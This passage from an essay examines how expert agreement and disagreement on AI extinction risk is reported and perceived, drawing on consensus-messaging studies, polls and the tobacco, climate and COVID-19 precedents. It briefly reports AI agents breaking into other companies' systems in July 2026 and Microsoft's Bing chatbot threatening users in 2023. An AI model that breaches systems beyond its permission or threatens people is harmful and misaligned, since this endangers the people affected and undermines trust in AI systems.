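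Sceptics can also make a claim sound more uniform. In his headline, Marcus denies that AI *is going to* kill all humans by 2030, but Coxon had written that it *could*.

The labels in news reports suggested how much weight to give each person. Axios, Semafor and Zeteo called Hinton the "godfather of AI", although The Next Web noted that several researchers share that nickname. He earned it by helping to invent the technology, which is different from knowing whether it will kill us. Stanciuc's report called Hubinger "a serving executive", and Hopkins's headline called him Coxon's "safety chief", though Coxon had worked on training models, not safety.

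Axios called Coxon an "insider" on 9 September, and the next day he was described as a "low-level" employee. Outlets also disagreed about how long he had been at Anthropic. Axios wrote four months, Tenbarge wrote about six weeks, or "at most a few months", and TechSpot dated his move to July, which would make it about two months. Marcus thought it absurd to call him entry-level after more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. These details affect what he could know about Anthropic much more than what he could know about the industry.

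### A hundred million views

The same warning had attracted much less attention before. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to Americans having turned against data centres in the meantime, and partly to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and when they repeat it, they make it more plausible to others. This can happen to a true claim as easily as to a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he is right or wrong.

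A cascade can also make agreement look larger than it is. Lichtenberg briefly makes this mistake by counting "over 100 million accounts on X" as evidence that opinion has shifted. X counts a view each time somebody sees a post, so a view count includes repeat views and views by people who disagree with the post.

The idea of a cascade, in which people copy a belief from others, fits the public and politicians better than it fits the researchers who replied. Many of the researchers had held these views for years, and Amodei and Altman had signed the extinction statement in 2023. For them the thread may have worked more like an open letter, by showing that it was safe to say in public what they already said at work. The two processes look the same from outside, because in both one post leads to dozens of similar ones.

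Later coverage often assumed that the belief itself was spreading. On 15 September TIME promised a look inside "the industry's growing alarm" in its cover story, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026). In November Sandle introduced the new survey of AI researchers as a sign that unease was "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners". But it had already spread beyond them by 2016, when the median researcher in AI Impacts' first survey gave a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

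## How expert agreement and disagreement affect public opinion

Campaigners publicise what experts think because they expect this to change people's minds. Psychologists have tested this many times on climate change and vaccines, and a few times on AI. Messages about expert agreement usually change what people think the experts believe. They have much less effect on people's own beliefs, and researchers still dispute whether the messages affect support for policies.

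### The gateway belief model

Much of this research uses the gateway belief model, which the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues put forward in 2015 with data from 1,104 Americans. The idea is that a person's estimate of how many experts agree is a gateway to the person's other opinions. For climate change, the steps are:

1. Someone reads that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening.
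2. The reader had guessed that about two-thirds of them agreed, and now raises that estimate.
3. The higher estimate makes the reader more confident that climate change is real and that people cause it, and more worried about it.
4. These beliefs and worries make the reader more willing to support public action.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports an experiment with 10,527 participants. Those who read the 97 per cent message gave estimates of scientific agreement 0.47 standard deviations higher than a control group's, which puts the average reader above about 68 per cent of that group. Their belief in climate change was only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations higher and their worry 0.05 higher, which puts the average reader above 52 to 54 per cent of the control group. The message had no direct effect on support for public action.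 Two earlier meta-analyses had found similar-sized effects on perceived agreement and beliefs.

The team also tried a longer message, which added that 88 per cent of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, but it worked no better. Perhaps there was less to correct, since participants had underestimated the 97 per cent figure by 12 percentage points on average but the 88 per cent figure by only 4. The participants were not typical of their countries, as two-thirds had a university degree.

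The dispute over policy support goes back to the 2015 experiment. Kahan (2017), in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, reanalysed its data and found that people who saw the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, replied that the message did change key beliefs, and that the model predicts an effect on support only through those beliefs.

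An indirect effect can exist but be too small to detect. In the 27-country test, about a fifth of the effect on perceived agreement carried over to beliefs. If a fifth of the effect on beliefs then carried over to support, support would rise by about 0.02 standard deviations. An experiment would need nearly 80,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, and a change that small would hardly matter to a politician.

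The evidence is also weaker for the last step than for the first. Researchers can randomly assign who sees the message, but not whose beliefs change. People who report both stronger beliefs and more support may simply be the ones most eager to give the answers they think the researchers want.

### Two vaccine experiments

Experiments on COVID-19 vaccines gave conflicting results. For *Communicating doctors’ consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (2022), Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues surveyed Czech doctors in February 2021 and found that 89 per cent of the 9,650 who answered trusted the vaccines. Only 24 per cent of the doctors they contacted had replied, but 88 per cent of Czech doctors later got vaccinated, which provides a check on the result that surveys about extinction lack.

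The public greatly underestimated doctors' trust in the vaccines. In a sample of 2,101 adults, the average guess was that 61 per cent of doctors trusted them, and the most common guess was 50. Bartoš and colleagues then showed the doctors' real answers to a random half of the sample. Two weeks later, this group's estimates were about 5 percentage points higher than the control group's. By July, when any adult could get a vaccine, its vaccination rate was about 4 points higher too, and the difference lasted until the study ended in November. Since 70 to 75 per cent of the control group were vaccinated, the message had reduced the number of unvaccinated people by roughly a seventh.

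In *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, Czarnek and Kossowska (2024) found that people in Poland who thought more scientists considered the vaccines safe also trusted the vaccines much more (a correlation of 0.69). In an experiment, they then told some people that 97 per cent of medical scientists believed the vaccines were safe. Estimates of agreement rose by about 9 points, but attitudes hardly changed. Support for measures such as vaccine certificates changed by 0.01 points on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.08. A further experiment with 1,051 people also found no significant change in attitudes or in plans to get vaccinated.

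The Polish correlation is probably due mainly to trust in scientists. People who trust scientists tend to like vaccines and to assume that scientists agree about them, so the two opinions go together even if neither causes the other.

Timing may explain why the Czech message worked and the Polish one didn't. Czech participants saw theirs before most of them could get a vaccine. By the time Polish participants saw theirs, vaccines had been free and easy to get for months, and people who were still unvaccinated had probably made up their minds. The Czech message also showed charts from a survey of the country's own doctors, while the Polish one was a sentence or two of text. Both studies found evidence for the first step of the model, so their results differ only on the later steps.

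### When people see experts disagree

False balance in the news can change what people believe. Czarnek and Kossowska cite earlier experiments in which misleadingly balanced accounts of vaccine safety made people less certain. In *The Gateway (mis)Belief Model*, van der Linden and three colleagues tested whether climate misinformation lowers perceived agreement and thereby support for action. Van der Linden told PsyPost that it is harder to predict which beliefs or emotions misinformation will affect than which ones a consensus message will affect.

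These studies concern false impressions of disagreement, whereas experts on AI risk really disagree. Real disagreement could also affect how people see the experts. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), a survey experiment with 2,545 Americans, examined whether consensus messages change people's views of climate scientists as well as of the climate. Up to about 40 per cent of the messages' effect on climate beliefs came from people seeing the scientists as more credible, especially as more skilled. Open disagreement may therefore make scientists look less skilled, but this is an inference from a study of agreement, and some people may trust scientists more for admitting what they don't know.

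In surveys between 2023 and 2025, Americans trusted AI researchers less than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they worried that AI research has dangerous unintended consequences, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*. People with low trust can still learn what experts think, although they may not care. In Poland, those who distrusted scientists revised their estimates of expert agreement more than others did, because their first guesses were lower.

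### Experiments on AI

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), the most direct application of the model to AI, reports two experiments with consensus messages about AI's benefits. The messages raised perceived agreement, which led to more favourable beliefs and more hope, and these in turn increased support for AI research. The effects on support were again indirect, so Kahan's objection may apply to them too.

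In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with 2,440 US adults. Some read that experts predicted AI could replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, while others read nothing about timing. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that, taken together, the predictions made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment. They did not change support for limits on automation, a universal basic income or money for retraining. Only the 2060 prediction significantly raised people's worry about losing jobs. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) suggests that this date may have seemed more credible than an imminent upheaval. If so, experts who predict rapid change may persuade fewer people than those who predict slower change.

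Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested Tim van Erven's complaint that talk of extinction distracts from urgent problems. In three experiments, 10,800 participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present effects on society, or its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones, and stayed concerned about immediate risks after reading the headlines about catastrophe. This is good evidence that such talk does not distract the public, but it could still distract researchers or politicians, whom the experiments did not cover.

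None of these experiments tested whether telling people what share of experts consider AI dangerous changes their fears and policy preferences. The gateway belief model, which comes from research on other subjects, is therefore untested for AI risk.

Consensus messaging may not transfer well from climate change to AI. A climate campaigner can cite 97 per cent agreement, but surveys of AI researchers offer no comparable figure. Seventy per cent of AI Impacts' respondents said society should give safety research more priority. That is a clear majority, but readers can also see that almost a third did not say so. The median estimate of a 5 per cent chance of extinction doesn't measure agreement, and some readers will find it alarming while others find it reassuring.

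The effect would also depend on what people already believed. In the Czech experiment, the message increased vaccinations only among people who had underestimated doctors' trust in the vaccines. Suppose somebody who followed the news in September 2026 came to think that 80 per cent of AI researchers expect extinction within the decade. An accurate summary of the surveys would lower that estimate and, according to the model, also make the person less worried.

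### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both raising counterarguments and drawing out the case for alarm, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them anonymously answered the same questions before and after the event. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

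The audience was already worried, with a median estimate of the risk in the 40 to 60 per cent band. Afterwards the median was in the 60 to 80 per cent band, and the mean had risen from 50.5 to 56.9. Most people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it, and the less they had known about the subject, the more likely they were to raise it:

| How much they had heard or read before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
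|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.)

The results are weak evidence that the talk worked on newcomers and failed with experts. The 20 per cent is two people, and if each had been equally likely to move either way, both would have moved down one time in four. The experts' knowledge was also self-reported. Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people who had just heard several new arguments might have rated their knowledge lower than they would have an hour earlier, which could explain part of the pattern.

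The study had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree, even anonymously. The audience was also far from typical. Before the talk, 93 per cent agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence calling the risk of extinction a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of 1,001 US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The event also tested the effect of an hour of argument, not the effect of telling people how many experts agree.

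### Experts and the public compared

Americans are much less optimistic about AI than they would be if they adopted the average expert's view. For reports published in 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 US adults. Fifty-six per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Pew's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years* also found large gaps between the two groups on whether AI will raise productivity or come to think on its own. According to an interview by the podcast host Robert Wiblin with Pew's Eileen Yam, 56 per cent of the public were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 25 per cent of experts, and 13 per cent of the public would trust AI with important decisions, compared with 51 per cent of experts.

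German research has found similar results. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public on 71 possible developments, such as AI creating many jobs or regarding humans as a threat. The experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging a development's overall value, so better information about the risks alone might not close the gap. The groups largely agreed about AI in medical diagnosis and crime, but differed over letting it decide legal cases or make political decisions. Each person rated only 15 developments, so only about 25 experts rated each one, which makes the overall pattern more reliable than any single comparison.

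In the same paper, Brauner and colleagues repeat an old mistake about Müller and Bostrom's survey. They write that a third of its experts considered superintelligence "bad" or "extremely bad". The experts actually gave a bad outcome an average probability of roughly one third.

The evidence conflicts on whether experts or the public worry more about AI's risks. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked experts and registered US voters about 18 risks, from misinformation to the collapse of civilisation. Voters thought the risks were more likely and more harmful than experts did, and wanted slower development. But on LEAP's question about a deadly or very costly AI-driven event by 2050, the public was far less worried than the experts. Experts and the public also worry about different things. In work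 by Imagining the Digital Future, experts were more concerned than the public about AI's effects on inequality and relationships, and less pessimistic about its effects on leisure and access to reliable information.

### Five polls on the speed of AI

In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) collected five national polls from 2026. Between 55 and 77 per cent of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop:

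| Pollster | Dates | Respondents | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Companies should slow down (43%) or stop (12%) | 55% |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Companies should slow down (47%) or stop (30%) until someone can evaluate safety | 77% |
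| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls were about a week apart and differ by 22 points, far more than their margins of error. The most likely reason is their wording. Quinnipiac's question included a reason to slow down or stop and a point at which companies could speed up again. Support for stopping was two and a half times as high in the Quinnipiac poll as in the CBS poll, whose headline was that Americans want to slow development "but not stop it".

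Democrats are more concerned about AI than Republicans, but in three of the four polls with results by party, a majority of Republicans also said that AI was moving too fast. In the fourth, by CBS, 41 per cent of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop.

Someone can think AI is moving too fast without fearing extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and also about jobs.

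Four of the polls were taken after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, but they can't show that these warnings changed anyone's mind. In January, 59 per cent of the voters Fox News polled already thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. The later figures are higher in three polls and lower in one, but each pollster asked a different question. To measure a change, a pollster would have to ask similar people the same question before and after the warnings. The warnings also came within weeks of reports that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, so even a repeated question could not separate their effects.

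## Comparison with tobacco, climate and COVID-19

Claims about what scientists agree on can mislead in two ways. Companies or campaigners can make a well-supported finding look disputed, as cigarette makers did with lung cancer, or officials and scientists can present an open question as settled, as happened several times in the first year of COVID-19. Writers who compare AI with earlier disputes mostly choose examples of the first kind. The second deserves as much attention, because experts disagree about AI's worst risks far more than they did about smoking in 1964 or global warming in 2013.

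### Cigarettes and lung cancer

In the early 1950s several studies linked smoking to lung cancer. The heads of the biggest American cigarette companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton to plan a response, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. In January 1954 the companies and several growers' groups placed an advertisement, reproduced in Frontline's *A Frank Statement*, in 448 newspapers. Citing "distinguished authorities", they told readers that lung cancer has many possible causes, that there was "no agreement among the authorities regarding what the cause is", and that nobody had proved that cigarettes were one of them.

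Some of what the tobacco companies said was defensible in 1954. Lung cancer has several causes, and some eminent scientists doubted the new statistics. The companies also promised to pay for research through a committee led by a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity". But Hill & Knowlton ran the committee, one floor below its offices in the Empire State Building. Brandt (2012) argues in *Inventing conflicts of interest* that the whole campaign depended on creating such ties between industry and academics.

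Scholars call this kind of campaign manufactured doubt, which *The science of spin* defines as deliberately misrepresenting knowable facts to promote an agenda. A company can do this without faking any results. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) uses a computer model to show that the tobacco strategy can, in principle, be very effective. One reason is that honest studies sometimes get the wrong answer by chance. Suppose half of all people develop a cough each winter, and a product raises this to 60 per cent among its users. A study of ten users has a 37 per cent chance of finding five coughs or fewer, which would show no sign of harm. A study of 100 users has only about a 3 per cent chance of finding 50 or fewer. If researchers run many small studies, the company can publicise the third or so that find no harm and ignore the rest.

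Nobody can say exactly how much the tobacco companies' campaign achieved, because smoking was already part of everyday life, even among doctors and legislators, and the companies also gave politicians a great deal of money.

In 1962 the US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, announced a committee to review the evidence on smoking. He invited health charities, government agencies, the American Medical Association and the tobacco industry's lobby group to nominate members. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*, candidates qualified only if they had taken no previous stand on tobacco. The ten members reviewed more than 7,000 articles. In January 1964 they concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men and probably causes it in women, according to CDC's *A History of the Surgeon General's Reports on Smoking and Health*. They estimated that average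 smokers were nine to ten times as likely to develop the disease as non-smokers.

The choice of neutral members impressed even the industry. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, chief lawyer of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, warned colleagues in a memo later published by PBS that they would have to face the conclusions of "a responsible and qualified group" with no previous commitment. Yeaman also wrote that nicotine was addictive, which the official consensus did not yet recognize. Terry's committee, which had less evidence, called smoking a habit.

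The tobacco industry's most famous document dates from 1969, five years after the report. In it, somebody at Brown & Williamson, probably a marketing supervisor called Robert Pittman, wrote "Doubt is our product", according to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*. The proposal was to add text about smoking and disease to cigarette advertisements, to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. By then the companies were trying to reverse a change in public opinion. The share of Americans who believed that smoking caused cancer had risen from 44 per cent in 1958 to 78 per cent in 1968.

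Doubt still helped the tobacco companies in court and in Congress, where they had lobbied for a mild warning on packets. In 1972 Fred Panzer of the industry's lobby group described the method as creating doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it", according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Institute*.

### Where the 97 per cent comes from

Fossil fuel companies used some of the same methods as tobacco companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the working group set up after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, uses both industries as case studies for AI. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the warming projections by ExxonMobil's scientists proved accurate, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. In 1991 the Western Fuels Association spent $510,000 on a campaign to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)".

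John Cook and colleagues tried to answer such campaigns by counting papers. For *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013), they searched for peer-reviewed papers from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change", and found 11,944. Two volunteers rated whether each abstract endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming, without seeing the authors' names. The pairs at first disagreed on about a third of the abstracts. They compared reasons, and a third person settled any remaining disagreements.

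| Position in the abstract | Abstracts | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are causing global warming | 3,896 | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| None | 7,930 | 66.4% | – |
| Humans have little or no effect | 78 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| The cause is uncertain | 40 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

One could object that the denominator should include the two-thirds of abstracts that took no position, in which case only a third of climate papers endorse the consensus. *Climate Consensus and ‘Misinformation’* (Legates, Soon and colleagues, 2015) went further, counting only abstracts that endorsed the claim that humans caused *most* of the warming since 1950, and got 0.3 per cent.

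Cook and his co-authors replied that scientists don't use abstracts to repeat what everyone in the field accepts. Hardly any current geology papers state that the continents move, so the same objection would also rule out a consensus on plate tectonics. The reply is good but slightly circular, because silence implies agreement only if the field already agrees. An image recognition paper that doesn't mention extinction is not evidence of its author's view of AI risk.

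The team's second method avoids this circularity. They asked 8,547 authors to rate their own full papers, and 1,200 replied. Where abstracts took no position, the authors judged that more than half of the papers endorsed human causation. Of the papers that the authors rated as taking a position, 97.2 per cent endorsed it. The response rate was only 14 per cent, about the same as in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but in this case the team could check the answers against abstracts by people who had not replied, and the two methods agreed.

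The objection is partly right. The 97 per cent includes abstracts that only imply a human contribution of unstated size, so it supports "humans are causing warming" better than "humans are causing most of it". Surveys that asked publishing climate scientists various versions of the question have mostly found agreement of 90 per cent or more. Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues pointed out in *Reply to 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* that even the economist Richard Tol, who attacked the study's methods, agreed that the literature "overwhelmingly supports" human causation. A later paper, *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, reached the figure in its title by searching for sceptical papers in a random sample of 3,000 published since 2012.

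The political argument over climate change continues. In July 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency moved to revoke its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The administration relied on a report by five climate contrarians whom the energy secretary had picked, according to E&E News' *National Academies clap back at Trump team on climate*. Terry, by contrast, had chosen people who had taken no side. In September the National Academies answered that the evidence of harm was "beyond scientific dispute". The agency still revoked the finding, and Earthjustice describes its lawsuit in *Trump’s EPA Rolled Back the ‘Endangerment Finding.’ We’re Taking Them to Court* (2026).

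### "NOT airborne"

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on Twitter: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." Its experts believed the virus travelled mainly in droplets that soon fall to the ground, so they told people to wash their hands and keep at least a metre apart. But they had no proof that it could not float further. Eighteen days earlier, 61 people had gone to a choir practice in Washington State, one of them with symptoms. Investigators later counted 52 confirmed or probable cases among the other 60.

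That July, the physicist Lidia Morawska and the infection researcher Donald Milton published an appeal in *Clinical Infectious Diseases*. They and their supporters, 239 scientists in all, asked health authorities to recognise airborne spread and recommend better ventilation. Within days, WHO accepted that it could not rule out such spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. It did not plainly use the word "airborne" on its public information page until December 2021.

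The delay had a lot to do with which experts WHO listened to. Specialists in hospital infection control used a rule that droplets larger than five micrometres quickly fall, but aerosol scientists knew that much larger ones can cross a room. Linsey Marr, an aerosol scientist at Virginia Tech, and her colleagues later traced the rule to an apparent mix-up with tuberculosis research on the size of particle that can reach deep into the lungs.

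The 239 signatures didn't prove that the virus was airborne. Better evidence included infections between separate rooms in quarantine hotels and live virus collected from hospital air. Scientists now accept that people catch COVID-19 by breathing in the virus, both at close range and across a room, but it is still uncertain how many infections happen each way.

### The Lancet statement on the virus's origin

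In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* supporting their Chinese colleagues. They wrote that they "strongly condemn conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". Early genetic studies suggested that the virus came from wildlife, but they could not show whether a virus collected from wildlife had escaped from a laboratory by accident. Many readers took the statement to rule out such an accident too.

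The signatories declared no competing interests. In November 2020 a campaign group published emails showing that Peter Daszak had drafted the statement. Daszak ran EcoHealth Alliance, which had passed American grant money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory most often suspected of a leak. In June 2021 *The Lancet* invited the signatories to reconsider their declarations and published a much longer one from Daszak.

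Most experts still favour a natural origin for COVID-19, and a hidden interest doesn't make that explanation false. In a survey that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published in 2024, 168 experts gave a natural origin an average probability of 77 per cent and a research accident 21 per cent. A WHO advisory group found in June 2025 that most of the available evidence pointed to spread from animals, but it could not exclude a laboratory leak without data that China had not shared. The CIA leans towards a leak, with low confidence. The origin is still an open question, and scientists knew much less about it in February 2020.

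### Two petitions about lockdowns

In October 2020 three epidemiologists from Harvard, Oxford and Stanford launched the Great Barrington Declaration at the offices of a free-market think tank. They proposed letting people at low risk live normally and build up immunity through infection, while society protected the old and the ill. Ten days later other scientists replied in *The Lancet* with the John Snow Memorandum, which called the plan a dangerous fallacy and urged governments to suppress the virus until vaccines arrived. Its title began "Scientific consensus on the COVID-19 pandemic", although thousands of scientists and doctors were signing the declaration. In a private email, Francis Collins, who ran the US National Institutes of Health, called the three people who had launched the declaration "fringe epidemiologists".

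John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who had criticised lockdowns, tested the idea that the declaration was a fringe view. In a 2022 paper in *BMJ Open*, he found that 21 of the declaration's 47 original key signatories (45 per cent) and 15 of the memorandum's 34 (44 per cent) were among the most-cited researchers in their fields. The two groups differed more on Twitter, where all 34 of the memorandum's key signatories had accounts, compared with 19 of the declaration's 47.

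The result is good evidence that both sides had distinguished supporters, but it can't show what most experts thought because it covers only people who signed. The 81 key signatories also came from 30 scientific fields, and a researcher can be highly cited in one of them without knowing much about epidemics.

Events supported the memorandum's main point. Vaccination began in Britain that December, so people who had avoided infection until then could get protection far more safely. But the memorandum also stated that there was no evidence of lasting immunity after infection. Later studies found that infection protects well against severe illness for many months, though much less well against catching new variants. Researchers still argue about how much compulsory lockdowns added to what people were doing voluntarily, and about whether long school closures were worth the harm to children. The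 argument about schools is partly about values, so a scientific consensus could not have settled it.

### Five points of comparison with AI

The table sets the danger of human extinction from AI beside three of the earlier disputes.

| | Smoking, 1964 | Warming, 2013 | Airborne COVID-19, March 2020 | Extinction from AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | In death records | Partly observed, partly forecast | Under way | Forecast |
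| Industry's public position | Denial | Mostly doubt | No single industry | Divided |
| Underlying science | Settled | Settled on the cause | Open | Open |
| Relevant experts | Fairly clear | Fairly clear | Disputed | Disputed |
| Cost of waiting | Large and steady | Growing, hard to reverse | Large within weeks | Anything from nothing to everything |

The column for AI would look different for other dangers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, drawing on the first International AI Safety Report, separates risks with clear evidence of harm, such as scams, faked sexual images and biased decisions, from risks with still-growing evidence, such as loss of control. Researchers can count victims for the first group, as they did with smoking.

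The working group argues that governments needn't wait for victims in the second group either, since nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause immense harm. That is true, but the prediction about a bomb is based on well-tested physics, and forecasts of extinction from AI have no similarly tested theory behind them.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives a different reason not to wait. A clean record can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, which helps to explain why managers discounted warnings. But Challenger's engineers could point to seals damaged on earlier flights, so the example supports taking near misses seriously more than acting without evidence. The closest equivalent in AI is the agents that broke into other companies' systems in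 July 2026.

Casper and colleagues make the fullest comparison between AI and tobacco. They describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook", in which an industry casts doubt on a danger and then says the evidence is too weak to justify a law. To illustrate it, they ask readers to guess who made three similar statements about waiting for evidence. The statements came from a cancer doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress writing about SB 1047 in 2024, and the physicist Fred Singer opposing action on climate change in 1990.

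The quotations sound alike, but the doctor spoke a year after Terry's committee had reviewed 7,000 articles, and so was wrong about the evidence. Someone who said the same about a danger that researchers had hardly studied could be right. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the evidence for each danger. Cotra thinks the evidence on AI will almost certainly not become as strong in time as it is for tobacco or climate change.

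The comparison also assumes that industry sides with the doubters, and some of it does. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued for keeping to existing rules until researchers understand what AI adds to the risks of other computer systems. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* has 17 authors, and Casper and colleagues also found that five of them had not disclosed ties to companies, including Meta and several start-ups. In October 2024 the authors added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but they did not name the companies. The *Lancet* statement had the same fault. The undisclosed ties are a reason to read the paper carefully, but not to reject it. Its authors wanted AI companies to disclose more, which tobacco companies had fought against.

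Some AI companies warn of the danger themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. A similar step for a cigarette maker would have been to print a cancer warning in 1953. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* therefore says that it does not mean to attribute the motives of tobacco or oil companies to AI firms.

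A company can warn about AI and also oppose a bill to regulate it. OpenAI's chief executive signed the extinction statement, and the company later opposed SB 1047. A company can also speak freely about future dangers but say little about a present failure. Casper and colleagues note that after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong.

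Distrusting claims that benefited the industry was a simple rule that worked well for tobacco. It gives no clear answer for AI, because companies can gain from warnings as well as from reassurances. Lawsuits and leaks exposed tobacco executives' files and revealed what they privately believed. Nobody outside the AI companies has comparable records, so it is too early to say how well the companies' private assessments match their public ones.

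A less direct comparison concerns research funding. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) summarises work arguing that AI firms, like tobacco and fossil fuel companies before them, influence what researchers study. AI firms control much of the data and computing power, fund academics and sponsor conferences. This could skew the evidence even if every researcher is honest, as in the example of the small studies. But they also pay for safety research that produces alarming results, so the direction of the bias is less obvious than it was with the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

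Disputes over who counts as an expert were easier to resolve for climate change than for AI. In a 2009 survey, 82 per cent of Earth scientists agreed that human activity significantly affects global temperature, compared with 97 per cent of the 77 who actively published on climate. When agreement rises with knowledge of the subject, it is reasonable to give specialists' views more weight. This reasoning works less well for AI safety, which many people study because they are already worried about AI.

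The debate about AI more closely resembles the argument over airborne spread of COVID-19. WHO consulted real experts, but the question was partly about the physics of small particles, which was outside their expertise. A panel of the best machine-learning researchers could make a similar mistake about AI's dangers, because those also depend on security, economics and how governments behave.

A government that tried to copy Terry by appointing people who have taken no public position would struggle to find ten prominent ones, because so many have signed a letter or given a probability. Casper and colleagues also cite research finding that a large majority of academic computer scientists have taken money from big technology companies or worked for them.

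The harm from waiting differs most. Delay over smoking killed a great many people, but Terry's committee found that a smoker's risk falls after quitting, so late action still helped. For climate change, the Stern Review for the British government put the cost of inaction at 5 to 20 per cent of world output every year, and the cost of cutting emissions at about 1 per cent. Economists have disputed those figures, but they could calculate them. No one can confidently make the equivalent estimate for extinction from AI, and stopping AI would also mean giving up benefits, including new medicines, that cigarettes never offered. The California working group adds that people can refuse to smoke but can't opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole.

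When a problem is urgent, people are tempted to claim more agreement than exists, as the John Snow Memorandum did. Governments can act on an open question without pretending that scientists have settled it. In March 2020, WHO could have said that it did not know whether the virus was airborne and advised people to open their windows in case it was. Asking AI companies to report dangerous incidents is a similarly modest precaution.
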